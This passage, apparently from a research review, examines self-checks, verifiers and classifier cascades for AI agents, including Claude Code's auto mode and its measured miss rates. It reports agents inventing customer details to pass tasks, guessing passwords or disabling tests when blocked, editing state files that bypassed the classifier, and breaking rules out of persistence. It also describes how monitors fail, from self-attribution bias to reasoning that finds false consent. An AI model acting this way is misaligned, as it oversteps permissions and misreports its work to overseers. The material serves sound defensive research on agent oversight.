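The last column gives the share of all problems where verifying turned a right answer wrong. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, that is about 11 answers when the model always verified and 5 when it verified selectively. On the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, always verifying turned about 16 right answers wrong and fixed about as many wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday multiple-choice questions, it turned more than three right answers wrong for every wrong one it fixed.

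Verification appears to help a lot on MATH500 mainly because the 4,096-token limit cut off many first attempts. On GSM8K, Dip and colleagues separated finished attempts from those that were cut off. The model finished 1,281 of 1,319 attempts and got 95.7% of the finished ones right. Verifying all the finished attempts lowered their accuracy to 94.6%. The longer first attempt matched selective verification on both maths benchmarks and used 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. Dip and colleagues therefore advise developers to adjust the length of the first attempt before adding a second call.

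### How far these results carry over to safety

None of these studies includes a dangerous action, but their counts of spoiled answers are still relevant to safety checks because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, just as most of the GSM8K answers a model reviews are already right. In the earlier example with two dangerous actions in 1,000, a self-check that wrongly rejected 1.25% of the harmless actions would stop about 12 of them and at most two dangerous ones.

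A review that is useless in maths could still be worth running before a delete command. In maths, spoiling a correct answer loses as much as fixing a wrong one gains. When an agent is about to delete something, wrongly rejecting the action may mean one retry, whereas wrongly allowing it may destroy a month's work.

A safety check is also easier than a maths review in that it only has to detect a problem. The software can block the action without knowing what the agent should have done instead. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that detecting and correcting errors are largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model's correction rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do as a safety check.

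### Standing reminders in agents that use tools

In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which no single screen looks dangerous. In one, a user asks an agent to handle a request to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub temperature as 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent causes harm if it books the session without connecting the two facts. Each of the 600 scenarios has a safe twin, for example one with the water at 32 °C, and the researchers read the outcomes from server logs.

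They then added one sentence to the instructions of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, telling it to check the screen before acting for anything that made the action unsafe:

| Share of runs with the harmful action | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 77.6% | 50.0% |
| General reminder to check | 55.5% | 28.3% |
| User states the specific danger | 7.4% | 2.1% |

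The general reminder prevented 28% of the harmful actions without extended reasoning and 43% with it, but reduced the share of safe tasks completed by 5.4 and 2.7 percentage points, respectively. That is a good result for one added sentence, though well below the 60% recall assumed in the worked examples. Stating the specific danger prevented at least 90% of the harmful actions, but a user who already knows the danger has little need for a check to find it.

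Extended reasoning alone reduced harmful actions by about 28 points, slightly more than the reminder did, and the two together reduced them by 49. This is some evidence that Dip and colleagues' advice to let the model think longer first also applies to safety, at least for this model.

A reminder has much less harm to prevent in the strongest models. Without one, at low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took none of the harmful actions and GPT-6.1 Sol took 3.6%. But they completed only 78% and 84% of the safe twins, compared with at least 98% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the reminder on Opus or Sol, and it might make them stop even more harmless work.

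*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that explicit warnings lowered the rate of unsafe actions for most models and types of risk, though the size of the reduction varied.

Longer reminders can conflict with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules. With the file, one agent, Codex CLI, fell from 99.0% to 67.7% on hidden tests of its code, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The file told agents to add keys that stop a repeated request from running twice, and also to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI followed the first rule where the tests required the second. Three of the four agents also worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a security boundary. Behind a blocking filter, they tried to cross one only 5 times in 90 runs (3 without the file and 2 with it), too few to show whether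 the file improved safety.

An agent's persistence, its tendency to keep working until a task is complete, also works against a reminder. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) studied tasks that agents could complete only by breaking a documented rule. Persistence doubled the rate of violations across four models, from 29.2% to 58.3%.

Agents seem to make fewer unsafe requests when they have an acceptable way to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on obstacles that only a person could remove, such as a folder they had no permission to change. In 98.6% of runs the agents collected enough evidence to know they needed a person, but they made an average of 39 more tool calls afterwards. Some guessed passwords or disabled tests. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using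 it, the share of runs with such unsafe requests fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives the agent a similar option to quit through instructions alone. Its stricter prompt tells the agent to quit unless at least one of its possible next actions is definitely safe.

### Asking just before the action

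Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of asking the question immediately before an irreversible step, when the model knows exactly what it is about to do. They copied runs at the page where the next click would confirm the booking. One copy continued as normal, while the other first had to say whether the action should go ahead. The question reduced harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points without extended reasoning and 11.5 with it.

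The model answered that the action should stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful cases when the important fact was in the booking site's own record on the current screen, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact was in an email it had read several screens earlier.

The researchers also asked the same models the question outside the run, showing them all the relevant pages together. With extended reasoning, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of harmful cases and 9% to 15% of safe ones. Without it, they said to stop in 62% to 73% of harmful cases and 38% to 44% of safe ones. A reasoning model can therefore recognise most of these dangers when asked separately with the evidence in front of it, but it loses much of that ability when asked in the middle of the task.

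*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) gives another reason to ask separately. Models rated an action as safer when it was presented as their own than when the identical action was not. The bias was strongest for actions they had just produced. A developer who tests a self-check on other agents' actions may therefore overestimate how many of the agent's own dangerous actions it will catch.

Asking a model to check for safety before it starts a task can work well in simpler settings. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested models on ordinary text tasks that involved harmful material. When the prompt asked for a safety check first, the harmful response rate fell below 5% for several older models. The request itself contained the material to judge, so the models didn't have to recall a fact from several screens earlier.

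Even a correct verdict may not stop the agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that refused a malicious request and later began carrying it out, because the software did not treat the refusal as final. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that in 81% to 87% of the harmful runs by a later DeepSeek build, the model had noted the conflict in its written reasoning before it confirmed the booking. Questioning the model before an action is therefore much more useful if the software blocks the action when the answer is no.

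### Whether reminders fade over a long run

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested whether agents still follow a rule they received much earlier. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue cleaning without mentioning approval. The researchers ran each of 103 scenarios five times, varying the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule.

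In 1.0% of runs with a short history, the GPT-5.5 agent finished the task but broke the rule, whether or not the user repeated the rule. With a long history, that rate rose to 12.4% when the user didn't repeat the rule and stayed at 1.0% when the user did. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than many working agents accumulate.

On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder in the prompt reduced unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate fell to 4.3% when a system stored the user's rules and repeated the relevant one to the model. Restating a 20-token rule at each of 50 steps would add only 1,000 new tokens, so the difficulty is choosing the right rule, not the number of tokens.

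The evidence that length alone makes instructions fade is mixed. OpenAI has said that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that software that summarises old context to save space may drop safety rules, because they seem irrelevant until the agent breaks them. But it also describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending machine business, and their breakdowns showed no clear link to how full the context was. Dhuri looked for fading over three coding steps, but the result was inconclusive. Dhuri also planned to test restating a rule at every step but did not run that part of the study.

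Reminders can also be triggered by events during the run. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues used ordinary software to detect signs that an agent was stuck, such as a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change permissions. When it detected such signs, the software added a short prompt to review what work was still possible and a partly completed form for requesting help. Qwen3-Coder-30B requested help in 42.5% of blocked runs, up from 16.3%. Its success rate on unblocked tasks barely changed, from 50.3% to 49.0%, probably because the prompt rarely appeared when nothing was wrong.

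### The case for and against self-judgement

The main argument against self-checks is the risk of correlated misses. An agent that has misread "clean up old branches" will probably rely on the same reading when asked whether the deletion is authorised. A fresh copy of the model doesn't have that reasoning in its context, though it has the same training. The FEVER runs that stayed stuck on one answer through repeated attempts show that retrying can achieve little when the cause of the error remains.

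The argument for self-checking is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. It is hard to find the prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply them and check the result. Similarly, tidying a repository takes many decisions, while checking whether the user mentioned the server takes only one. The ten-point gain from answer revision on GSM8K fits this argument. But *MatSciBench* notes that checking a solution in materials science often takes nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem.

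The separate questions that Zhou and colleagues asked show roughly how far a model's errors as an agent and as a checker overlap. The models with extended reasoning failed to flag 3% to 10% of all the harmful cases, and 11% to 19% of the cases where the same model had caused the harm as an agent. The errors are therefore correlated, but a separate self-check would still have caught more than 80% of the harm that the agents did.

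A self-check would probably catch less in real use, because the researchers chose the relevant pages for the model, and a live check would have to find them in a long trajectory. False alarms on 9% to 15% of safe cases would also be far too many for a check on every action, though ordinary work should be easier to clear because each safe case in the test differs from a harmful one by a single fact. A self-check run this way, in a fresh context and with the power to block actions, is close to a separate verifier inside the agent's loop.

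## Experiments with checks inside the agent loop

A verifier inside the agent's loop can check every action, every fifth action, or only the actions that seem most important. A few experiments have recorded both how many tokens these checks use and how the agent's tasks turned out. One of them counts only the tasks that the agent finished without breaking a rule, while the others count all finished tasks, including those where the agent broke one.

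### Checking every action

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier that examines actions before they run. This study produced the τ-Bench result mentioned earlier, in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions rarely led to safe success. The agents worked on 50 airline tasks, such as changing a reservation, and 115 retail tasks, such as managing an order, while another model played the customer.

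A task counts as solved if the company's database ends in the right state. It counts as safely solved only if the agent also followed three kinds of rule. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing anything, get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction, and never make up details such as a user number. The researchers compared three designs:

- In the baseline, one model proposes each tool call or reply and the software carries it out immediately.
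- In Triad, the same model plays three roles in turn. A planner chooses the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it using general ideas of correctness.
- Triad-Safety is identical except that the verifier's prompt also contains safety rules for the company's procedures.

If the verifier rejects an action, the actor receives the reason and tries again. In one airline run, the actor tried to change a customer's flights without checking the customer's identity. The verifier flagged this, the actor asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and the task ended safely. The actor gets three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects all three, the software runs the last one anyway so that the conversation can continue, which is useful in an experiment but a poor default for a real safety check. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not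 Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the developer sets what happens when the revision budget runs out or the checker itself fails.

Sah and colleagues ran every design three times on each task with two small open models, for a total of 2,970 runs:

| Model and tasks | Design | Solved | Solved safely | Model calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
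| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | Baseline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 11.6 | 32,500 |
| | Triad | 25.3% | 0.7% | 24.6 | 86,300 |
| | Triad-Safety | 23.3% | 0.0% | 25.0 | 90,100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | Baseline | 21.2% | 0.0% | 13.1 | 32,100 |
| | Triad | 20.0% | 0.0% | 26.6 | 82,000 |
| | Triad-Safety | 21.5% | 0.6% | 26.3 | 83,300 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | Baseline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 18.0 | 58,300 |
| | Triad | 26.0% | 5.3% | 30.1 | 130,200 |
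| | Triad-Safety | 25.3% | 4.7% | 29.7 | 128,700 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | Baseline | 4.9% | 2.6% | 18.4 | 52,900 |
| | Triad | 5.5% | 4.4% | 31.0 | 114,300 |
| | Triad-Safety | 5.5% | 2.9% | 29.7 | 107,700 |

The designs with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the baseline and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Token use rose more than the number of calls because the planner's and verifier's messages stay in the context and later calls process them again.

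The verifier accounts for only part of this increase, since both designs also add a planner and the researchers didn't test a verifier without one. The counts also weight all tokens equally, so the cost difference would probably be smaller with caching.

### Why blocking did not make the runs safe

In the table, the safe success rate (SSR) with a verifier was never lower than in the baseline, and for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks it rose from 0.7% to about 5%. These figures don't support the wording "Enforcement reduces SSR", which Dantas and colleagues use for the finding in their review. The problem is that SSR was already close to zero in the baseline, because the agents broke a rule in nearly every task they solved.

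The most common violation was making up information. In one retail run, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for an account under the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The test system accepted the search, and the agent got credit for solving the task. Dantas and colleagues describe making up information as a way around a block, but this run used the baseline design, which has no verifier to block the agent.

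The verifier didn't stop the search under an invented name partly because its instructions were to approve any tool that searches for a customer's identity. The agent needs such tools to find out who the customer is.

The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, and it can hardly include these made-up details. The model used them in at least 600 of its 690 retail runs with a verifier. If the verifier had caught 94% of such attempts, those 600 or more would be the 6% it missed, and it would have rejected more than 9,000 others. It rejected only about 2,500 actions in the whole study. It seems to have had high recall on the violations it checked for and very low recall on the most common kind. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a check can never detect some faults, however often it runs.

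Sah and colleagues propose having ordinary software confirm that every identifier in a tool call came from an earlier result, but they didn't test this.

They also blame the agents' difficulty in recovering from a block. After the verifier rejected an action on policy grounds, the agents solved the task in only 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the type of task. But these models fail most tasks anyway. They solved 18.7% of the runs in which the verifier rejected something and no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of the runs with neither problem and only 7.7% of the runs with both. A rejection on its own seems to have done little damage, although the runs with rejections may have involved different tasks.

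Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which constrains the model as it writes so that its tool calls comply with the rules, instead of only refusing calls that don't. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the share of useful work done from 66.1% to 70.6%. A stronger model may also recover better from an ordinary rejection, but the experiment with two small models can't show whether it does.

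### Where the most expensive runs come from

When GLM-4-9B handled airline tasks with Triad, runs used an average of 130,200 tokens, but the 5% that used the most tokens each took at least 355,000. Sah and colleagues attribute these long runs to repeated blocking and revising. If the verifier rejects all three attempts in a turn, the system makes seven model calls (one by the planner, three by the actor and three by the verifier) for a single step. The rejected attempts and the reasons for rejecting them also lengthen the context for every later call.

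Such loops use many tokens, but they are too rare to account for all of the runs that used the most. The verifier rejected three attempts in a row in only 28 of the 1,980 runs that had a verifier (1.4%), and more than 95% of rejections weren't immediately followed by another. Separate rejections can still add up over a long conversation, and long conversations use many tokens even without a verifier. The top 5% of GLM-4-9B's baseline airline runs used at least 129,000 tokens each, more than twice the average. The runs that used the most tokens were therefore probably long conversations with scattered rejections, plus a few loops.

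More attempts rarely helped when an agent got stuck in a loop. In the 28 tasks where the verifier gave the same reason all three times, the agent succeeded only once. Stopping those runs or handing them to a person would have lost at most one solved task. Longer conversations didn't help much either. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising the limit further, up to 80, brought no more improvement. The rate of safe success stayed near zero throughout.

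### Checking at chosen moments

If checking every action is expensive, a developer might do better by choosing which actions to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. At each step the verifier covers, the agent proposes three or five possible actions and the verifier picks the most promising one. It doesn't look for dangerous actions. The experiment measured the share of tasks solved, so it doesn't directly show how much harm a check prevents.

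In the first round of tests, the agent ran on the model MiniMax-M2.7, which usually also served as the verifier:

| Steps the verifier covers | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, three candidates | 100% | 76.2% | 2.16 |
| Every step, five candidates | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
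| While the agent explores the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While it fixes the problem | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While it tests the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While it finishes up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Nearly every step, with a small verifier | 89% | 76.0% | 1.28 |

Checking the 4% of steps near the end gave the best result at close to the lowest cost, while checking every fifth step did slightly worse than not checking at all. But each result except the baseline comes from a single run through the 500 tasks. The two schedules differ by only eight tasks, and the baseline varied by about 1.4 percentage points, or seven tasks, over three runs, so the table doesn't establish which moments are best to check. It does show fairly clearly that checking every step costs more than twice as much for little or no gain.

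Each check on the final steps added roughly four times as much to the cost as a check in the every-fifth-step schedule, probably because the trajectory is longest at the end. The cost excludes the separate model that identified which phase of the work the agent was in.

The 4-billion-parameter verifier did about as well as the agent's own much larger model. Zou and colleagues treat it as free because they ran it on their own hardware, so the extra 28% is the cost of generating the alternative actions. A developer who pays for hardware to run the verifier would have to add that cost.

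They then trained this small model to decide when alternatives were worth generating. It scored each proposed action and triggered alternatives only if the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. Over repeated runs, this raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost. With another agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. A more expensive version of the earlier check, which used the agent's own model at every step, gave almost no improvement for either agent at 3.35 and 3.99 times the cost.

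The gains were similar on two agents, so they are less likely to be luck, though the spreads between runs overlap for MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers chose the low-score threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the 500 test tasks, which may have slightly inflated its result. They didn't tune the threshold separately for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The small model checks every step and flags some for a second check that uses more compute. The 3.4% figure covers only the flagged steps.

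Asking the agent for alternatives more often didn't help. On the 202 tasks, which the researchers chose because their outcomes varied more, the agent solved 72.3% when one version of the trained verifier asked for alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but only 67.2% when it asked at every step, slightly below the 68.5% baseline. The researchers suggest that the verifier had learned from very different actions and had trouble choosing between near-identical ones from the same agent. The success rate also fell, to about 70%, when the agent was told about the verifier and had to offer it a range of options, apparently because this disrupted the way the agent explored and fixed the code.

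Zou and colleagues also tested final review by having a model compare three complete attempts and pick the best. With MiniMax-M2.7, this solved 75.9% of tasks at 3.5 times the cost. Perfect picks from the same attempts would have solved 82.2%, so the model missed most of the opportunities to choose better.

### What a check at every step pays for

Zou and colleagues break down the cost of checking every step in a simple model. In one example, reading accounts for 80% of the agent's normal cost and writing for 20%, cached text costs a fifth of the full price, and the agent proposes three actions at each step. The costs, as a share of the cost of a run without checks, are:

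- 100% for the normal run
- 32% for rereading the cached history to generate two more actions
- 40% for writing those two actions
- 80% for the verifier to read the history
- 40% for the verifier to write its reasoning

The total is 2.92 times the normal cost. Better decisions can shorten runs, but runs would need to be 66% shorter to offset the extra cost, and the largest reduction the researchers saw was 19%.

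A safety check that approves or rejects a single proposed action doesn't need the two alternatives. In the same example, it would cost 2.2 times as much as an unchecked run, or about 1.56 times as much if the verifier could also read the history from the cache. The multiples in this study therefore probably overstate the cost of a simple safety check on every action.

The best times to check may also be different for safety than for programming. A check near the end suits programming because the agent can still correct its code before submitting it, but it is too late to prevent irreversible actions earlier in the run.

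### Advice as well as blocking

*SKILLSENTRY* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the tokens needed for frequent checks in a different way. The system monitors an agent as it works through a skill, a document that explains how to do a certain type of task. Before the agent runs, a language model turns the document into a list of steps and adds advice based on earlier successes and failures. During the run, ordinary code compares each planned action with the list.

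When the agent reaches a new step, the code gives it the advice for that step and blocks any action that requires an earlier step the agent has skipped. In one example, the agent tried to adjust economic data for inflation before converting the quarterly figures to annual ones. The code returned a message identifying the missing step, and the agent did the conversion. The code also blocks actions that have led to failure before, but allows them if the agent tries again. The agent can't finish until it has completed all the required steps.

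The researchers tested this on 15 skills with Claude Code and Codex, using two models for each. Average success rose from 62.6% to 77.7%. The agents used 8.7% more tokens and 7.8% more turns, and the checking code took about 0.8% of the running time. Because the agents succeeded more often, they used 11% to 14% fewer tokens per solved task.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the advice. Without it, the system could still block actions and require missing steps, but success averaged 65.3%. When the initial instructions contained all the advice, success averaged 73.5%. Giving each piece of advice at the relevant step added four percentage points, which fits the earlier evidence that agents can overlook a rule given long before it applies.

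The 8.7% doesn't include preparation, which took 50 practice queries per skill and the model calls to extract lessons from them. Lu and colleagues also kept only skills that every agent had completed at least once in five attempts, so the system improved work the agents could already sometimes do. They say its aim is reliable execution rather than safety. If the checking code fails, the action goes ahead.

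### When to interrupt a harmful run

Choosing when to check is harder when the aim is to prevent harm, because steps that look acceptable alone may be harmful together. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and later sends an email that may leak them. The paper calls this safety drift and argues that a monitor can't detect it by judging each step separately.

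That argument concerns how much a check reads, not how often it runs. A check just before the email is sent could catch the leak if its input also included the document. Dantas and colleagues mention a robot-plan checker that worked best when it was given five actions at a time. A window that short might suit household tasks but not long runs.

Even a monitor that sees the whole history has to decide when to act. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 trajectories, treats this timing as a separate skill from recognising danger. A monitor that stops the agent too early disrupts normal work, and one that waits too long may let the agent do something irreversible. Neither mistake shows up in a score that only measures whether the monitor correctly labelled the run as safe or unsafe.

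Most training data has the same limitation. *StepSafe* (2026) notes that existing datasets usually label a whole trajectory as safe or unsafe, without identifying which step called for intervention or what earlier evidence justified it. It adds labels for individual steps and rewards a monitor for each decision. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) generate pairs of trajectories with the same history but a safe action in one and an unsafe action in the other, so a model trained on them can't rely on a suspicious history alone to classify an action as unsafe. *StepGuard* uses one model both to check actions before they run and to audit finished trajectories, so a developer could compare the two uses without changing the checker.

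### The comparison that is missing

Developers often can't tell from published work how much overhead a check would add. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that enforce safety rules on agents and found overhead figures for only one, AgentSpec, which takes milliseconds to evaluate each rule. No study in their review reported how much the checks lengthened an entire task.

None of these experiments compares how much harm gets through under different checking schedules that use the same number of tokens. Sah and colleagues recorded broken rules but didn't vary how often the verifier ran, while Zou and colleagues varied the schedule but counted only solved tasks, and neither study held total token use equal. Dantas and colleagues also found no study that consistently reported, for the same tasks, safe success, overhead and the range of safety rules a system could express.

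To compare schedules of checks directly, researchers would plant a dangerous opportunity at a known point in each task and give every schedule the same number of tokens. One schedule might use 100,000 tokens on 20 short checks, another on two long reviews, and a third only on checks before irreversible actions. The researchers would count the harmful actions that got past the checks and the tasks that the agent still completed safely. They would need about 350 dangerous cases per schedule to distinguish reliably between one that stops 60% of the harm and one that stops 70%.

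## Tests of a cheap screen backed by a costlier reviewer

The verifier that Zou and colleagues trained for coding agents scored every proposed step but triggered extra work on only 3.4% of steps. This is a cascade, in which a check that uses few tokens screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. The best-documented cascade for agents' actions is auto mode, the Claude Code feature that decides which commands can run without the user's approval. Anthropic has published auto mode's error rates with and without the second check, and two independent research groups have tested it on harder cases.

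### What a cascade costs and what it catches

Suppose the screen costs c₁ per action, the reviewer costs c₂, and the screen passes on a share f of all actions. Then:

average cost per action = c₁ + f·c₂

At the prices in the earlier worked example, a $0.002 screen that sends 10% of actions to a $0.05 reviewer costs an average of $0.007 per action, about a seventh of the cost of reviewing everything. Sending 5% lowers the average to $0.0045. The average can't fall below $0.002 because every action goes through the screen.

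The system blocks an action only if the screen flags it and the reviewer agrees. Its recall is therefore a product:

recall = r₁ × r₂

The cascade's recall is r₁ × r₂, where r₁ is the screen's recall and r₂ is the reviewer's recall on the dangerous actions that the screen flagged. If r₁ is 95% and r₂ is 90%, the cascade catches 85.5% of dangerous actions. The reviewer checks only the actions that the screen flagged, so it can't recover the 5% of dangerous actions that the screen missed. It can only lower recall, by clearing dangerous actions that the screen had caught.

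The reviewer removes false alarms. If the screen flags 10% of harmless actions and the reviewer upholds one in 20 of those flags, the two together block only 0.5% of harmless actions. The developer can therefore give the screen a low threshold for flagging, since a doubtful flag adds one review and doesn't interrupt the agent.

### How auto mode works

Auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, sorts actions into three tiers:

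- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because users can review them later through version control, which records every change.
- Everything else goes to a classifier before it runs, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

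The classifier is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long prompt that contains more than 20 rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and instructions for deciding what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

The model first screens the action by writing a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it receives the same prompt again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Only this reasoning stage can block the action.

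Because the two stages read the same text, the reasoning stage gets almost all of its input from the cache. How much the cascade saves depends on whether the fast filter can use the cache too. With a 20,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of reasoning at Opus 5.5 prices, the filter costs 8 cents if it reads the prompt afresh, and the reasoning stage adds 1.4 cents when it runs. If the filter passes on 8.5% of actions, the cascade costs about 8.1 cents per action on average, compared with 9 cents for reasoning about every action. If the check on the previous action left nearly all of the prompt in the cache, the cascade costs about 0.5 cents per action, compared with 1.4 cents, a saving of more than 60%. The cascade also saves time in both cases, because most actions wait for only one token of output.

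The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so the agent can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is fine. It removes tool results because they are the main way hostile instructions planted in a file or web page could reach the classifier. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent if they look like an attempt to hijack it.

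Anthropic also tested the classifier with everything included in its input, and the classifier did worse on the real cases of overstepping. With the shorter input, though, it can't always trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

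Anthropic measured the fast filter alone and then the whole cascade:

| | Fast filter alone | Filter plus reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, and these errors made up more than half of the cascade's misses.

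The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Recall probably fell, though, because the miss rate also tripled on the much larger synthetic set.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find something that looks like consent. This may be why the reasoning stage missed more dangerous actions than a filter told to block when in doubt.

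Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the reasoning stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. That is roughly 780 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a false alarm costs 2 cents for a retry, as in the earlier example, the reasoning stage is worth having only if the average missed action does less than about $16 of harm. If a false alarm takes $5 of a person's time, the limit is about $3,900.

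The 2-cent figure is probably too low for auto mode, because the system stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It then asks the user to step in, or ends the run if no user is present. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, harmless work alone would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

### Why most blocks can still be wrong

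In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, only one alarm in 21 was real. The share of correct blocks, called precision, depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous actions are among those that the system checks. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to three possible base rates:

| Dangerous actions | Correct blocks, fast filter alone | Correct blocks, whole cascade |
|---|---|---|
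| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

If one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, for example, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The fast filter flags about 93 of these and about 8,500 harmless actions, so about 1% of its flags are correct. The cascade blocks 83 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones, so about 17% of its blocks are correct.

The reasoning stage therefore makes each block about 16 times as likely to be correct, but five in six blocks are still false alarms. This matters most if people have to review them. The base rate also varies between projects, so a team can't assume its blocks will be correct as often as another team's, even with the same classifier.

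### A stress test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that made clear what the user wanted but not exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. The requests were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. The researchers varied how explicit the request was, how many items it could match, and whether the agent was working in a low-risk or high-risk part of the system.

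The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised:

| Actions | Number | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Changes the classifier checked | 160 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits that auto mode doesn't check | 93 | 100% | 0% |

Unchecked file edits accounted for 36.8% of all changes and about the same share of the dangerous ones (51 of 142). The project folders contained files that recorded the state of the system, such as a list of stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead. Auto mode treats edits inside the project as routine, so it didn't check them, though the agent wasn't trying to evade the classifier.

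The commands were missing because of the test environment, and many projects don't contain files like these. But some teams control live systems through configuration files, and an ordinary edit to one can have serious consequences before anyone reviews it.

The classifier missed most of the dangerous actions it did examine, so checking the edits as well wouldn't have solved the problem. Across all changes, including the unchecked edits, auto mode missed 94.4% of dangerous actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range, although part of this difference comes from the mix of jobs. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to large batches and doesn't verify whether each item belongs to the user. Verifying that would require information about the system, which appears mostly in the tool results that auto mode withholds from the classifier.

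In the high-risk settings, the classifier's miss rate for all changes fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of harmless actions it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It seems to have blocked more actions overall without becoming much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

Even so, 27 of its 49 blocks (55%) were correct, compared with 17% in the worked example. The difference again comes from the base rate. More than half of the changes in this test were dangerous, so even a classifier that missed most of them was right more often than not when it blocked a change.

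The agent finished 32.8% of tasks safely and correctly with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks. The difference is only four tasks, with one run of each, so it could be chance.

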